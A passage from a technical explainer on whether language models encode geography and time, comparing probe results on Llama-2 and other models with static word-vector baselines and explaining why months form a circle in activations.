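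The probe for time does much better. Its error hardly changes when a whole century is left out of the fitting data, so it must be using something that varies smoothly from one century to the next. The task is also easier, since the fitting data includes the centuries before and after most held-out ones, and people who lived around 1700 share much of their vocabulary with people who lived just before and after them.

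Two more checks support a shared scale. Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole types of name, such as all natural landmarks, and the world error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. The error for artworks rose more, from 0.159 to 0.271, although the probe still put them in nearly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to the activations' leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Such a probe has a few dozen weights instead of thousands, so it can memorise much less. With few components, the probe already ordered the places well but still predicted their coordinates poorly. The network seems to hold a rough east–west and north–south ordering that accounts for a noticeable share of the variation in its activations, and the probe needs its many other weights to turn that ordering into degrees.

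### Neurons that follow place and date

These results show only that a probe can read this information. To find out whether the network reads it too, Gurnee and Tegmark looked at individual neurons. A neuron, one unit of a feed-forward block, computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and adds back a fixed vector scaled according to the result. If a neuron's input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, the network has a component that reads or writes what the probe reads.

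The researchers found individual neurons whose activity follows the latitude, longitude or date of a name, across every type of name in the dataset. Nobody had trained these neurons on coordinates, so the objection that the probe supplied the geometry doesn't apply to them. The researchers call this very strong evidence that the model has learned these features and uses them. It is better evidence than a probe, but a neuron can follow latitude closely and still have little effect on what the model writes.

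The researchers' most direct test used neuron 3610 in layer 19 of the 7B model, whose activity has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. They gave the model the title and creator of a famous work followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token had to give the decade. Then they held the neuron's activity at a fixed value regardless of the text, and repeated this for a range of values. For a song, a film and a book, changing this one neuron was enough to change the predicted decade. For comparison, they did the same with nine random neurons from the same layer. The experiment is small, with one neuron in one model and three famous titles, but it does show that a quantity related to time can affect an answer about time.

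They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and searched Wikipedia text for the places where this most worsened the model's predictions. For one space neuron, nearly all of the ten worst cases were about climate. In an article on a place called Bom Jesus, the correct climate code, Aw, became about eight times less probable. The sentence already contained "tropical savanna climate", which is what Aw stands for, so the neuron may help the model write about the tropics without representing how far north a place is. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model uses an internal latitude to predict climate, which would be the kind of general use that Marcus asks for. A second space neuron mostly affected text such as "one of the oldest cities in Europe", where a marker for Europe would be enough.

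### Cities in the Atlantic

Davis, whose doubt about distances Marcus published, also proposed a test. If the model uses the map that puts North American cities in the Atlantic, it should get the distance from one of those cities to a correctly placed one wrong in a predictable way. Davis said he would bet "very long odds" that it doesn't. He also noticed that the map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the ends meet. This puts Suva in Fiji and Apia in Samoa about 350 degrees apart, when the actual difference in longitude is about ten degrees.

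The probe may cause part of the Atlantic problem. A regression with imperfect information pulls its predictions towards the average of the data. Much of the dataset is in North America and Europe, so that average is probably somewhere between or near them, and the pull would move the predicted locations of cities on the American east coast out to sea. To attribute the error to the network, one would have to show that its answers also put those cities too far east.

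The straight line is also the probe's. Gurnee and Tegmark asked for longitude as a single number, and a linear probe cannot return a circle when its target is a line. A short post titled *There is a globe in your LLM* tried a different target. The probe had to predict three coordinates for each landmark, its position in a solid globe:

$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\lambda, \quad y = \cos\varphi\sin\lambda, \quad z = \sin\varphi$$

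with φ for latitude and λ for longitude. In these coordinates, Suva and Apia are neighbours. The post used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and dropped about 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks, because the model could not say which country they were in. On held-out landmarks, the average miss was 535 miles in a straight line through the Earth, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin.

This answers one of Davis's points, because the activations contain enough information to join the two ends of the map. But it doesn't show that the network represents the world as a globe. If the activations only identified each place's country, a probe could fit a globe to them as easily as a flat map, because it could assign each country any coordinates. The post doesn't report a test with whole countries held out. It also used a tuned model, so its result is weaker evidence about next-word training than the Llama-2 map.

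Neither probe tests Davis's bet about distances. To settle it, researchers have to change the network's internal representation of a city's location and then check its answers.

### Moving a city inside the network

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried this within months, mainly with GPT-Neo, a base model with 1.3 billion weights. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude and then used a probe's error to edit the activation it reads. Each step changes the activation h slightly, in the direction that reduces the error most quickly:

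$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_t}$$

Repeating the step moves the probe's predicted coordinates for the city closer to the true ones, and reversing the sign moves them further away. For some of the probes, the error L was the distance over the Earth's surface, which avoids treating places on either side of the 180° meridian as far apart. Nonlinear probes did clearly better than linear ones on GPT-Neo, unlike on Llama-2, so a smaller model may store locations less linearly.

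In one experiment, the researchers trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the network's last layer. The classifier did better when they corrected the cities' positions in an earlier layer and worse when they made the positions less accurate, while random noise had no effect. Moving Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the scores of South American countries and lowered those of Asian ones, but not enough to change the final answer. The noise comparison makes this a fairly careful test, but because the researchers added the classifier themselves, the result shows only that a change in position carries through to the last layer.

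The other experiment measured how the edit affected the model's own predictions. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-Neo a city's name followed by "is located in the country of" and applied the edit at the last token of the name in layer 12. Pushing cities away from their true positions cut accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Moving them towards their true positions raised it by 0.18 percentage points. Chen and colleagues take the drop as proof that the model uses its spatial information. They suggest that the correction helped so little because the model was already performing close to its best.

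That explanation is hard to accept. Accuracy fell 50 points to nearly zero, so the model had been right only about half the time and had plenty of room to improve. If it used the position that the probe reads to work out a city's country, supplying the correct position should have fixed many of its wrong answers. Eighty steps in a harmful direction might also have caused the collapse by damaging the activation in other ways. For this experiment, the paper doesn't report the effect of random noise of the same size.

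Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues more generally that a match between activations and geography counts as representation only if the system exploits the match, meaning that its success depends on how good the match is. Words for nearby places tend to occur together, so activations that only match word statistics will also match the map. The linguist Sebastian Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, asked for baselines from older models for much the same reason, since even static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, contain some geographic information.

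To distinguish between the true map and the word statistics, Williams suggests that researchers edit the activations to match one or the other more closely and see which edit helps the model more. Chen and colleagues tried only the map. Williams adds that they scored the answers against the truth, whereas next-word training rewards the most likely continuation. The true answer and the most likely continuation seldom differ when the question is which country a city is in, so the scoring matters less here than the missing comparison.

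### Do answers follow the decoded values?

For dates, later experiments have found clearer effects. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for directions in Llama-2 13B that vary with a person's birth year, then pushed activations along them. The model normally answers 1902 when asked when Karl Popper was born. As the pushes in one direction grew stronger, it answered 1929, 1957 and 1968. Across 100 people not used to find the directions, the size of the push and the stated year had a rank correlation of 0.84. The corresponding correlation for longitude was only 0.55.

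The pushes often changed other answers too. In the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for other properties. Some spillover is reasonable, since someone born later usually dies later. But correlations this close suggest that the 7B model partly uses a general direction for "larger number". The gap was wider in the 13B model. The answers also moved in jumps, and seemed to move towards familiar numbers more than along an even scale. Pushing up the population of Zittau, a small German town, changed the answer to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world.

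A map or timeline should also support comparisons, and Heinzerling and Inui left open whether these directions affect them. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked a version of Llama-3 8B tuned to follow instructions whether one person was born before another and whether one city's latitude was higher than another's. They used only names for which the model had already given the correct year or latitude. They then shifted the activation of the second name along the relevant direction and counted how many answers flipped.

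The shift flipped many more answers than a random direction did for birth and death years, but it did little better than random for latitude. The model was also bad at comparing latitudes, with 56% correct under the best of ten wordings, where guessing would give 50%. This supports Davis more than anything in the original exchange does, because the model could state two latitudes correctly and still fail to say which was higher, so whatever held the latitudes was of little use for a new question.

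The result for years is better but has two weaknesses. Accuracy on birth years ranged from 50% to about 76% depending on the wording, and El-Shangiti and colleagues counted any changed answer as an effect, even if it didn't change in the direction that the shift predicts. A newer paper, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), tests a more specific prediction about time. It reports that in OLMo2-7B, an open model, swapping a single direction between prompts such as "In 1990, there" and the same words with another year shifts the tense of what follows. The year is written in these prompts, so the model doesn't have to recall it from a name, but its grammar does depend on something like an internal date.

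Evidence on distance itself is scarce. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) studied phrases such as "located two hundred miles from the city of" with 249 place names. Replacing activations with ones from a prompt that used "near" instead had a strong effect in the early layers at the token for "hundred". This shows where the network processes the number, but gives little evidence about whether it works out distances from a map.

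Tests of finished models point to the same weakness. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) describes MapEval, a 2025 benchmark of 700 questions about maps. None of the thirty models tested scored above 67%, and all scored more than twenty points below people. They did worst on distance, direction and route planning, as one would expect from a system that can roughly locate each city but doesn't work out the distance or direction between them. Newer models may do better.

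Next-word training can teach a model to give distances correctly if the text is about little else. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, invented a region of 100 by 100 kilometres with 1,024 named points. They continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on sentences that gave the distance and direction between two points but no coordinates. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model gave the distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%. With only 40% of the pairs, the error was 2.63%.

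A nonlinear probe could also read each point's position from the trained model. On points not used to fit the probe, its average error was 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 before the extra training. A table of memorised distances would not contain the missing pairs, so the model must have combined what it read about different pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that next-word training never produces a usable layout of space. It doesn't prove that the model calculates distances from the positions the probe reads, since the positions and the ability to calculate distances could have developed in parallel. Xia and colleagues also gave the model hundreds of thousands of exact measurements of one small region, whereas ordinary text mentions the distance between two towns only occasionally.

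## How much of the map is already in word associations

Writers often mention neighbouring towns together, so an article about Memphis is more likely to mention Nashville than Seattle. Psychologists showed long before Llama-2 that a rough map can be recovered from these patterns in text. If word counts already yield much of what a probe reads from Llama-2, the probe's success is weaker evidence that the network has built a map of its own.

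### Maps from word counts

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, studied the names of 50 large US cities in samples from three newspapers, each three to five million words long. They used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses each word's counts to 300 numbers. Two cities get similar numbers if they occur in similar paragraphs, even if no paragraph mentions both. A standard scaling procedure then arranged the cities in two dimensions, placing cities with similar numbers close together.

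The procedure received no coordinates, so the geometry could only come from the text. One axis of the sheet still correlated with longitude (0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper), and the other with latitude (0.32 to 0.44). Counting which city names occurred within a few words of each other, in a collection of a trillion words, gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.32. For comparison, 28 students in Memphis marked the cities on a nearly blank sheet, and their average positions had correlations of over 0.8.

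The maps from text also didn't establish which direction was north, because a mirrored map fits the similarities between cities equally well. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, point out this gap in the earlier work, but they also argue that forming a geographical map doesn't strictly require any spatial computation. Louwerse and Benesh (2012) showed in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* that co-occurrences of city names in Tolkien's novels predict where even these fictional cities lie in Middle-earth.

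Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, tested several sets of static word embeddings. For each set, they fitted a linear map from the vectors of 124 cities to positions on a globe, then tested it on 316 other cities. With random vectors, the typical error was about 10,000 kilometres. The median error was 1,159 kilometres for vectors from latent semantic analysis of Wikipedia and 2,116 kilometres for GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, when trained on six billion words. The worst errors were for cities that share a name with something more famous. The vector for "Kobe", for example, reflects the basketball player Kobe Bryant as well as the Japanese city.

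Early language models did no better. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared word2vec, another set of static vectors, with the small transformers BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on 3,527 cities. With a nonlinear probe, word2vec missed by 2,612 kilometres on average and large BERT, the best transformer, by 3,315. With a linear probe, large BERT missed by 3,077 kilometres and word2vec by 3,447. GPT-2, the only one of these transformers trained to predict the next word, had the largest error with both probes, around 4,500 kilometres. The predictions mostly fell on the right continent but were not precise. The comparison favours word2vec somewhat, since it was trained on a news collection dozens of times larger than BERT's training text.

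Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this work when they probed Llama-2. They thought Liétard and colleagues had found little geography because the largest model in that study had only 345 million weights. They also objected that other studies of word statistics covered just a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But they didn't test word vectors on their own lists, which is the kind of baseline Ruder asked for.

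### The Llama-2 lists without a transformer

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) provides that baseline for two of the lists, the places around the world and the historical figures. Barenholtz kept the same division into fitting and test names and the same kind of probe, but replaced Llama-2's activations with static vectors. For a name of several words, he averaged the words' vectors, which discards their order, and no network processes the name.

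On held-out places, the averaged vectors reached an R² of 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with word2vec and 0.59 with fastText, which also uses the spelling of words, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. For year of death, they reached between 0.42 and 0.57, compared with 0.79 for Llama-2-7B. A fixed vector for each word can therefore explain about half of the variation in where places are and when people died.

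To find out what such a probe might be picking up, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names varies with the places' coordinates. Places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". Places further west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities, and places further south are closer to "dengue", a tropical disease. Each of these words tends to appear in writing about particular parts of the world, though none gives a location.

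Averaging has the weakness that Konkol and colleagues met with Kobe, because it can't separate places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a vector of its own. Training fits this vector to predict the words around links to the article, and the other articles it is linked with. These entity vectors are still static, but each belongs to one particular place or person. On the 5,984 held-out places that have one, the results were:

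| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

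Barenholtz describes the entity vectors as matching Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. The two match on R², but the entity vectors' median error is twice as large. R² is based on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can outweigh hundreds of small improvements. To have a matching R² despite placing the typical town much more accurately, Pythia must make some very large errors. Llama-2 does better on both measures, and its median error is less than a third of the entity vectors'. The gap is smaller for year of death, where the entity vectors have an R² of 0.80 and a median error of 109 years, compared with 0.82 and 84 years for Llama-2.

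Barenholtz acknowledges that the entity vectors have two advantages. They come with the right place or person already identified, whereas a transformer has to work this out from the name, and they are trained on Wikipedia, the source of the lists. Wikipedia's links probably help too, since an article on a small town usually links to its district and often to its neighbours. Barenholtz presents the result as an existence proof that fixed associations can be enough once it is known which entity a name refers to.

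Llama-2 assigns each token a fixed vector before the first layer, as a static embedding does. The average of these vectors over a place name predicts latitude with an R² of 0.53 and longitude with an R² of 0.60, about the same as the word vectors. The rise to nearly 0.9 therefore happens in the layers, where the network processes the tokens together.

### Sorting by country

According to Barenholtz, most of what the layers add is better sorting of places into countries. The variation in latitude splits into two parts:

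$$\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2 \;=\; \sum_c n_c(\bar y_c-\bar y)^2 \;+\; \sum_c\sum_{i\in c}(y_i-\bar y_c)^2$$

Here ȳ is the mean over all places, ȳ with the subscript c is the mean of country c, and n is the number of places in that country. The first sum on the right measures how far countries lie from one another, and the second measures how far places lie from their own country's mean. In these data, differences between countries account for 96% of the variation in latitude and 97% in longitude. Guessing the mean position of each place's country would therefore give an R² of about 0.96, higher than even the largest Llama-2 model's.

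A small example shows how little a high R² can reveal about order within a country. Suppose that a cold country and a hot country have four towns each, and that a probe identifies the country correctly but scrambles the towns inside it:

| Town | True latitude | Probe's prediction | Country mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold A | 57 | 59 | 60 |
| Cold B | 59 | 63 | 60 |
| Cold C | 61 | 57 | 60 |
| Cold D | 63 | 61 | 60 |
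| Hot A | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Hot B | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Hot C | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| Hot D | 13 | 9 | 10 |

The probe's squared errors add up to 80. Predicting the overall mean of 35 degrees for every town would give 5,040, so R² is 1 − 80/5,040, or 0.98. But within each country, the correlation between true and predicted latitude is exactly zero. Predicting its country's mean for each town would halve the squared error to 40 and raise R² to 0.99, so the differences the probe predicts between towns in the same country only add error.

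Something similar happens with Llama-2. When Barenholtz replaced each of the probe's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Part of that gain comes from using the true country, which corrects predictions that had put towns in the wrong country. But the correlations within countries are low for every representation, and close to zero for GloVe.

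Barenholtz makes the same argument about time, and there it is less convincing. Differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variation in year of death, and within centuries no representation orders people well. But a century is only a stretch of the timeline. If a ruler is typically wrong by 95 years, as Llama-2's probe is, it will scramble people who died in the same century even if it has no notion of centuries. Suppose that a probe's errors have nothing to do with the boundaries between groups. Its correlation within groups then depends only on its R² and on s, the share of the variation that lies within groups:

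$$r_{\text{within}}=\sqrt{\frac{s}{\,s+(1-R^2)/R^2\,}}$$

For year of death, s is 0.004. The formula gives 0.06 for GloVe, 0.10 for Pythia and 0.12 for Llama-2, and the measured values are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.12. A smooth but inaccurate timeline would produce this weak ordering within centuries, so the ordering is not evidence that the models merely sort people by century.

For places, s is about 0.04 for latitude and 0.03 for longitude. A smooth map as accurate as Llama-2's would have within-country correlations of nearly 0.5 for latitude and over 0.4 for longitude. Llama-2's measured correlations are 0.36 and 0.24, and those for GloVe and Pythia are also well below what the formula gives. So for places, the probes sort by country better than they order towns within a country.

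Still, the activations contain more than these probes extract. A probe fitted to the whole world mostly learns to tell countries apart, because that reduces the squared error most. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a country label could linearly predict and fitted a new probe to the remainder. R² inevitably fell to almost zero, because differences within countries make up at most 4% of the total variation. But the new probe ordered places within their countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

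He then also removed whatever the static vectors could predict beyond the country, and the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. These word vectors therefore don't supply most of Llama-2's ordering within countries, at least not in a form that a linear map can find. The ordering may still come from markers for provinces or states, so it doesn't prove that the network has a continuous map. The tests with held-out countries left open whether the network places towns correctly within one country, and these results show that it does so moderately well.

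### Whole continents held out

In the original study, leaving a country out of the fitting data raised Llama-2's proximity error, but the error stayed well below chance. Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time. For every representation, R² over all the held-out places was negative for both latitude and longitude, so the predictions were worse than giving every place the average position. Llama-2's values were −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude.

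Some of this failure is unavoidable. With the Americas left out, almost no place in the fitting data has an American longitude, and the typical error of Llama-2's probe was 152 degrees. Latitude is a fairer test, because Canada, Mongolia and Japan all have places at European latitudes. With Europe left out, the typical error for European places was 34 degrees, roughly the difference in latitude between London and Timbuktu. When the probe was fitted on other places from every continent, its typical error in latitude was 3 degrees.

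The milder result for countries fits this. The probe can still use markers for larger regions when only Peru is missing, but when all of the Americas are missing, it has almost nothing to learn those markers' locations from. The scoring also differs, since R² counts every degree of a miss and proximity error does not.

We would expect both results if the network mainly represents regions within larger regions. They are strong evidence against a single latitude scale for the whole Earth that a probe could read on any continent, but they don't rule out another kind of map. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the network uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones. If so, a probe trained without a continent's reference points could not convert them into degrees, even though the network might use them well.

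The results are again better for time than for space. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and held out each in turn. Llama-2's R² was only 0.19, mainly because the probe has to extrapolate at the two ends of the timeline. Its median error was 509 years for people who died before about 1150 and 337 years for those who died after 1814. In the three periods between, the median error was 97 to 133 years, close to the 101 years it achieved when trained on people from every period.

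This agrees with the original finding that holding out a century hardly matters. But GloVe shows the same pattern, with errors of 156 to 183 years when a middle period is held out and 174 years when nothing is. The words around people's names change gradually enough for a probe to bridge a gap of two centuries, even when it uses GloVe vectors instead of a transformer's activations.

### What the comparison can decide

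Barenholtz grants that the transformers do better, sometimes by a lot, and he doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world. He also grants that his comparison can't fully distinguish a finer encoding of word associations from a different kind of structure. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and bigger ones might do better when a continent is missing. His averaged vectors also ignore word order, so they probably understate what associations can do.

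He also leaves out causal evidence. A static vector produces no text, so altering it can't change any output. These results therefore don't weaken the evidence from the neuron that shifts the predicted decade of a song, or from the directions along which Heinzerling and Inui shifted a model's answer for Karl Popper's birth year. Such causal evidence is fairly good for time but was already thin for place, where much of the argument had rested on the high R² on coordinates.

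The contrast between a map and word associations can also mislead, because word associations carry some geography themselves. People write about real places, so a network that learns these associations well will end up with a rough map. Neither an R² of 0.9 nor the finding that word vectors can reach 0.8 shows whether the model can use that map in the ways Marcus asks for.

### Embedding models and the same control

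A newer study needs the same comparison. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, examined commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for use in search. They chose a few pairs of places near opposite ends of a scale, added up the differences between the vectors in each pair, and scored every other place by its alignment with the sum:

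$$\text{score}(c)=\cos\Big(c,\ \sum_{(p,q)}(p-q)\Big)$$

With only two pairs of places as examples and Google's text-embedding-004 as the model, the scores of famous landmarks correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. The method has an advantage over a probe with thousands of weights because two pairs of examples can't teach it where each country is, so any order along the axis was already in the vectors.

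Feuerstein and colleagues compared their scores only with the true positions, not with static vectors or country means. A correlation of 0.94 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.89, and 0.80 to one of at most 0.64. On the Llama-2 list, knowing the country alone gives an R² of about 0.96. The lists differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but landmarks spread around the globe can easily produce such correlations if the countries are in roughly the right order. The vectors may contain more than that, but this experiment can't show it. Embedding models also usually receive further training that brings similar texts together, so they are weak evidence about next-word training.

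The researchers also tested whether longitude wraps around the Earth. They ordered cities eastwards from Tokyo to Manhattan, across the 180° meridian, and found a correlation of 0.93. However, they gave the model strings that included the country, such as "Manhattan, United States", so ranking a handful of countries correctly would be enough to produce that correlation.

For time, Feuerstein and colleagues ordered US presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, and daily news from 2020 to 2025, along an axis defined by particular dates. The ordering was good between those dates but failed beyond them. They conclude that the axis follows changes in subject matter and is not a general representation of time. In a preliminary result, however, the order survived when they masked years, events and people's names.

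Masking dates and names is a weaker control than it looks, because the words that usually accompany them remain. A masked speech from 1995 still has the vocabulary of 1995. In another part of his study, Barenholtz used short stories about twelve emotions, written by a language model told never to name the emotion or use a synonym. Averaged word vectors were still enough to identify the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

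## Why months form a circle and years form a curve

Inside GPT-2, the activations for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, with December next to January. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found this ring and another for the days of the week. Nobody built this order into the network. Word associations might produce the rings, since static word vectors already contain a rough map of the world, but it isn't obvious why associations would produce such a regular shape.

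In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Dhruva Karkada and colleagues mathematically trace the circle to a single regularity in text: how often two months appear near each other depends almost entirely on how many months apart they are.

### From word counts to vectors

Karkada and colleagues began by counting words in English Wikipedia. For every pair among the 25,000 most common words, they recorded how often the two occurred within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Let P with two subscripts be the frequency of a pair and P with one subscript the frequency of a single word. If two words had nothing to do with each other, the pair's frequency would be the product of the two single frequencies. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures how far each pair departs from this:

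$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\;\approx\;\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

A pair scores 0 if it occurs as often as expected by chance, 1 if it occurs three times that often, and −2 if it never occurs.

Some of the same researchers had shown in 2025 that training word2vec vectors comes close to solving the following problem:

$$\min_W \;\|WW^\top - M\|^2$$

Each row of W is one word's vector. To get an entry of WWᵀ, we multiply two words' vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results, so training pushes this sum towards the pair's entry in M. With a few hundred numbers per word, the vectors can't match all 625 million entries of M, so training keeps whatever matters most to the overall match.

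Eigenvectors make "matters most" precise. An eigenvector of M is a pattern, with one value for each word, that M merely rescales when it multiplies it. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue λ. M is a weighted sum of such patterns, and the best approximation to it with d numbers per word keeps the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues. Coordinate μ of word i is then

$$w_{i\mu}=\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}\;v_\mu(i)$$

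where v is the pattern, scaled to length 1. If the vectors have enough coordinates to reproduce the months' part of M, the leading eigenvectors of that part give the shape the months form.

### Four seasons by hand

A made-up case with four seasons is small enough to work out in full. Suppose that a season scores 1 with itself, 0.4 with each of its neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the matrix is

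$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0.1&0.4\\0.4&1&0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.4&1&0.4\\0.4&0.1&0.4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. It has four eigenvectors:

| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue | What the pattern separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 | Nothing |
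| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | Winter from summer |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | Spring from autumn |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 | Winter and summer from spring and autumn |

The pattern with the largest eigenvalue is the same for every season, so it disappears when researchers subtract the average vector before looking at a shape. The other three eigenvalues add up to 2.1. The two patterns with eigenvalues of 0.9 account for 1.8 of that, or 86%.

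With these two patterns as coordinates, winter is at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67), which are four evenly spaced points on a circle. The last pattern raises winter and summer by 0.27 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers call this shape a Pringle, after the crisp.

The seasons form a circle because the matrix is circulant and neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones. If every pair of different seasons scored 0.3, the matrix would still be circulant, but the last three eigenvalues would all be 0.7. No two directions would stand out, and each season would be equally far from the other three.

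### Twelve months

The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are the values of a cosine and a sine at quarter turns. This holds for any number of evenly spaced items. Let C(a) be the entry for two months that are a months apart, and take a wave that goes round k times a year, written as a complex number whose two parts are a cosine and a sine. Multiplying this wave by M gives

$$(Mv)_j=\sum_a C(a)\,e^{2\pi i k(j+a)/12}=\Big[\sum_a C(a)\,e^{2\pi i k a/12}\Big]\,v_j$$

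The bracket is the same for every month j, so M only rescales the wave, which makes the wave an eigenvector with the bracket as its eigenvalue. C(a) is the same whether the interval a runs forwards or backwards, so the sine and cosine waves share an eigenvalue, and plotting each month by its values on the two waves gives a circle. If co-occurrence falls smoothly as the interval grows, the wave that completes one cycle a year has the largest eigenvalue.

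Real months come close to this. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the analysis on a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average entry for each interval between months explained 87% of the variation between pairs. The months' first four principal components matched the predicted circles with an average cosine of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.35 for shuffled month names. Successive months were a median of 31 degrees apart, compared with 30 in a perfectly even ring.

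May is the main exception to the ring. The word "may" also expresses possibility, which shifts its static vector out of place, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the months' principal components. They found that in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, May stayed out of place through all the layers when the input was only the month's name. When the name followed "The month of the year is", May moved towards its place in the ring from layer to layer. Word counts can explain the ring, but separating the two meanings of "may" requires a network that uses context.

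### Years, places and straight-line probes

Years differ from months because the last one doesn't lead back to the first. The matrix is no longer circulant, but when co-occurrence falls exponentially with the interval, Karkada and colleagues could still derive the eigenvectors exactly. They are again waves, now with frequencies that needn't be whole numbers. With the years spaced evenly from −1 to 1, the eigenvalue of a wave with frequency k is

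$$\lambda=\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}$$

where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls. Slow waves again have the largest eigenvalues. The slowest puts most of the years in order but turns back slightly near the two ends, and the next separates the middle years from both ends. Together they trace an open curve like a horseshoe, and faster waves add ripples. A similar rippled curve turns up where a model counts the characters in a line of text.

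The researchers found this curve in word vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 and in Gemma's activations. In the word vectors, it has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has much more text about those years than about the years around them. In Gemma's activations, the curve is distorted because the model processes years digit by digit, so years a century apart, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations.

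The bend at the ends might help explain why Barenholtz's probes worked with a gap in the middle of the timeline but not with one at either end, though neither study tested this. A probe fitted to the nearly straight middle of a curve would make errors where the curve turns back.

Places vary along two dimensions, so the theory predicts that they form a curved sheet. For the 48 adjoining US states, Karkada and colleagues built an artificial matrix in which co-occurrence depended only on the distance between the states' centres. Its leading patterns varied slowly across the map, and so did the leading patterns in word vectors, a text embedding model and Gemma. The researchers judged this agreement by eye. They discarded Gemma's strongest pattern because it picked out states whose names take two tokens, such as West Virginia.

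The waves also explain why a linear probe can read a date or a latitude. The probe has to build a straight line, the true coordinate, out of sines. The first R sine waves on a line can explain this share of the variance in position:

$$R^2_{\text{probe}}=\frac{6}{\pi^2}\sum_{n=1}^{R}\frac{1}{n^2}$$

One wave gives a score of 61%, two give 76% and five give 89%, so a few slow waves are enough for a high score. The remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/R, where R is the number of waves.

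On a sheet, the waves can run in many directions, so the same number of components reaches a lower frequency. In general, the squared error with r components in D dimensions falls roughly as

$$\varepsilon^2\sim r^{-1/D}$$

Going from 10 components to 40 should cut the squared error to about a quarter for years, but only to about a half for places. In a test with word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, the error on the years used for fitting fell as predicted. The rule also fits the Llama-2 results, in which a probe with few components ordered places well but located them poorly.

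### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

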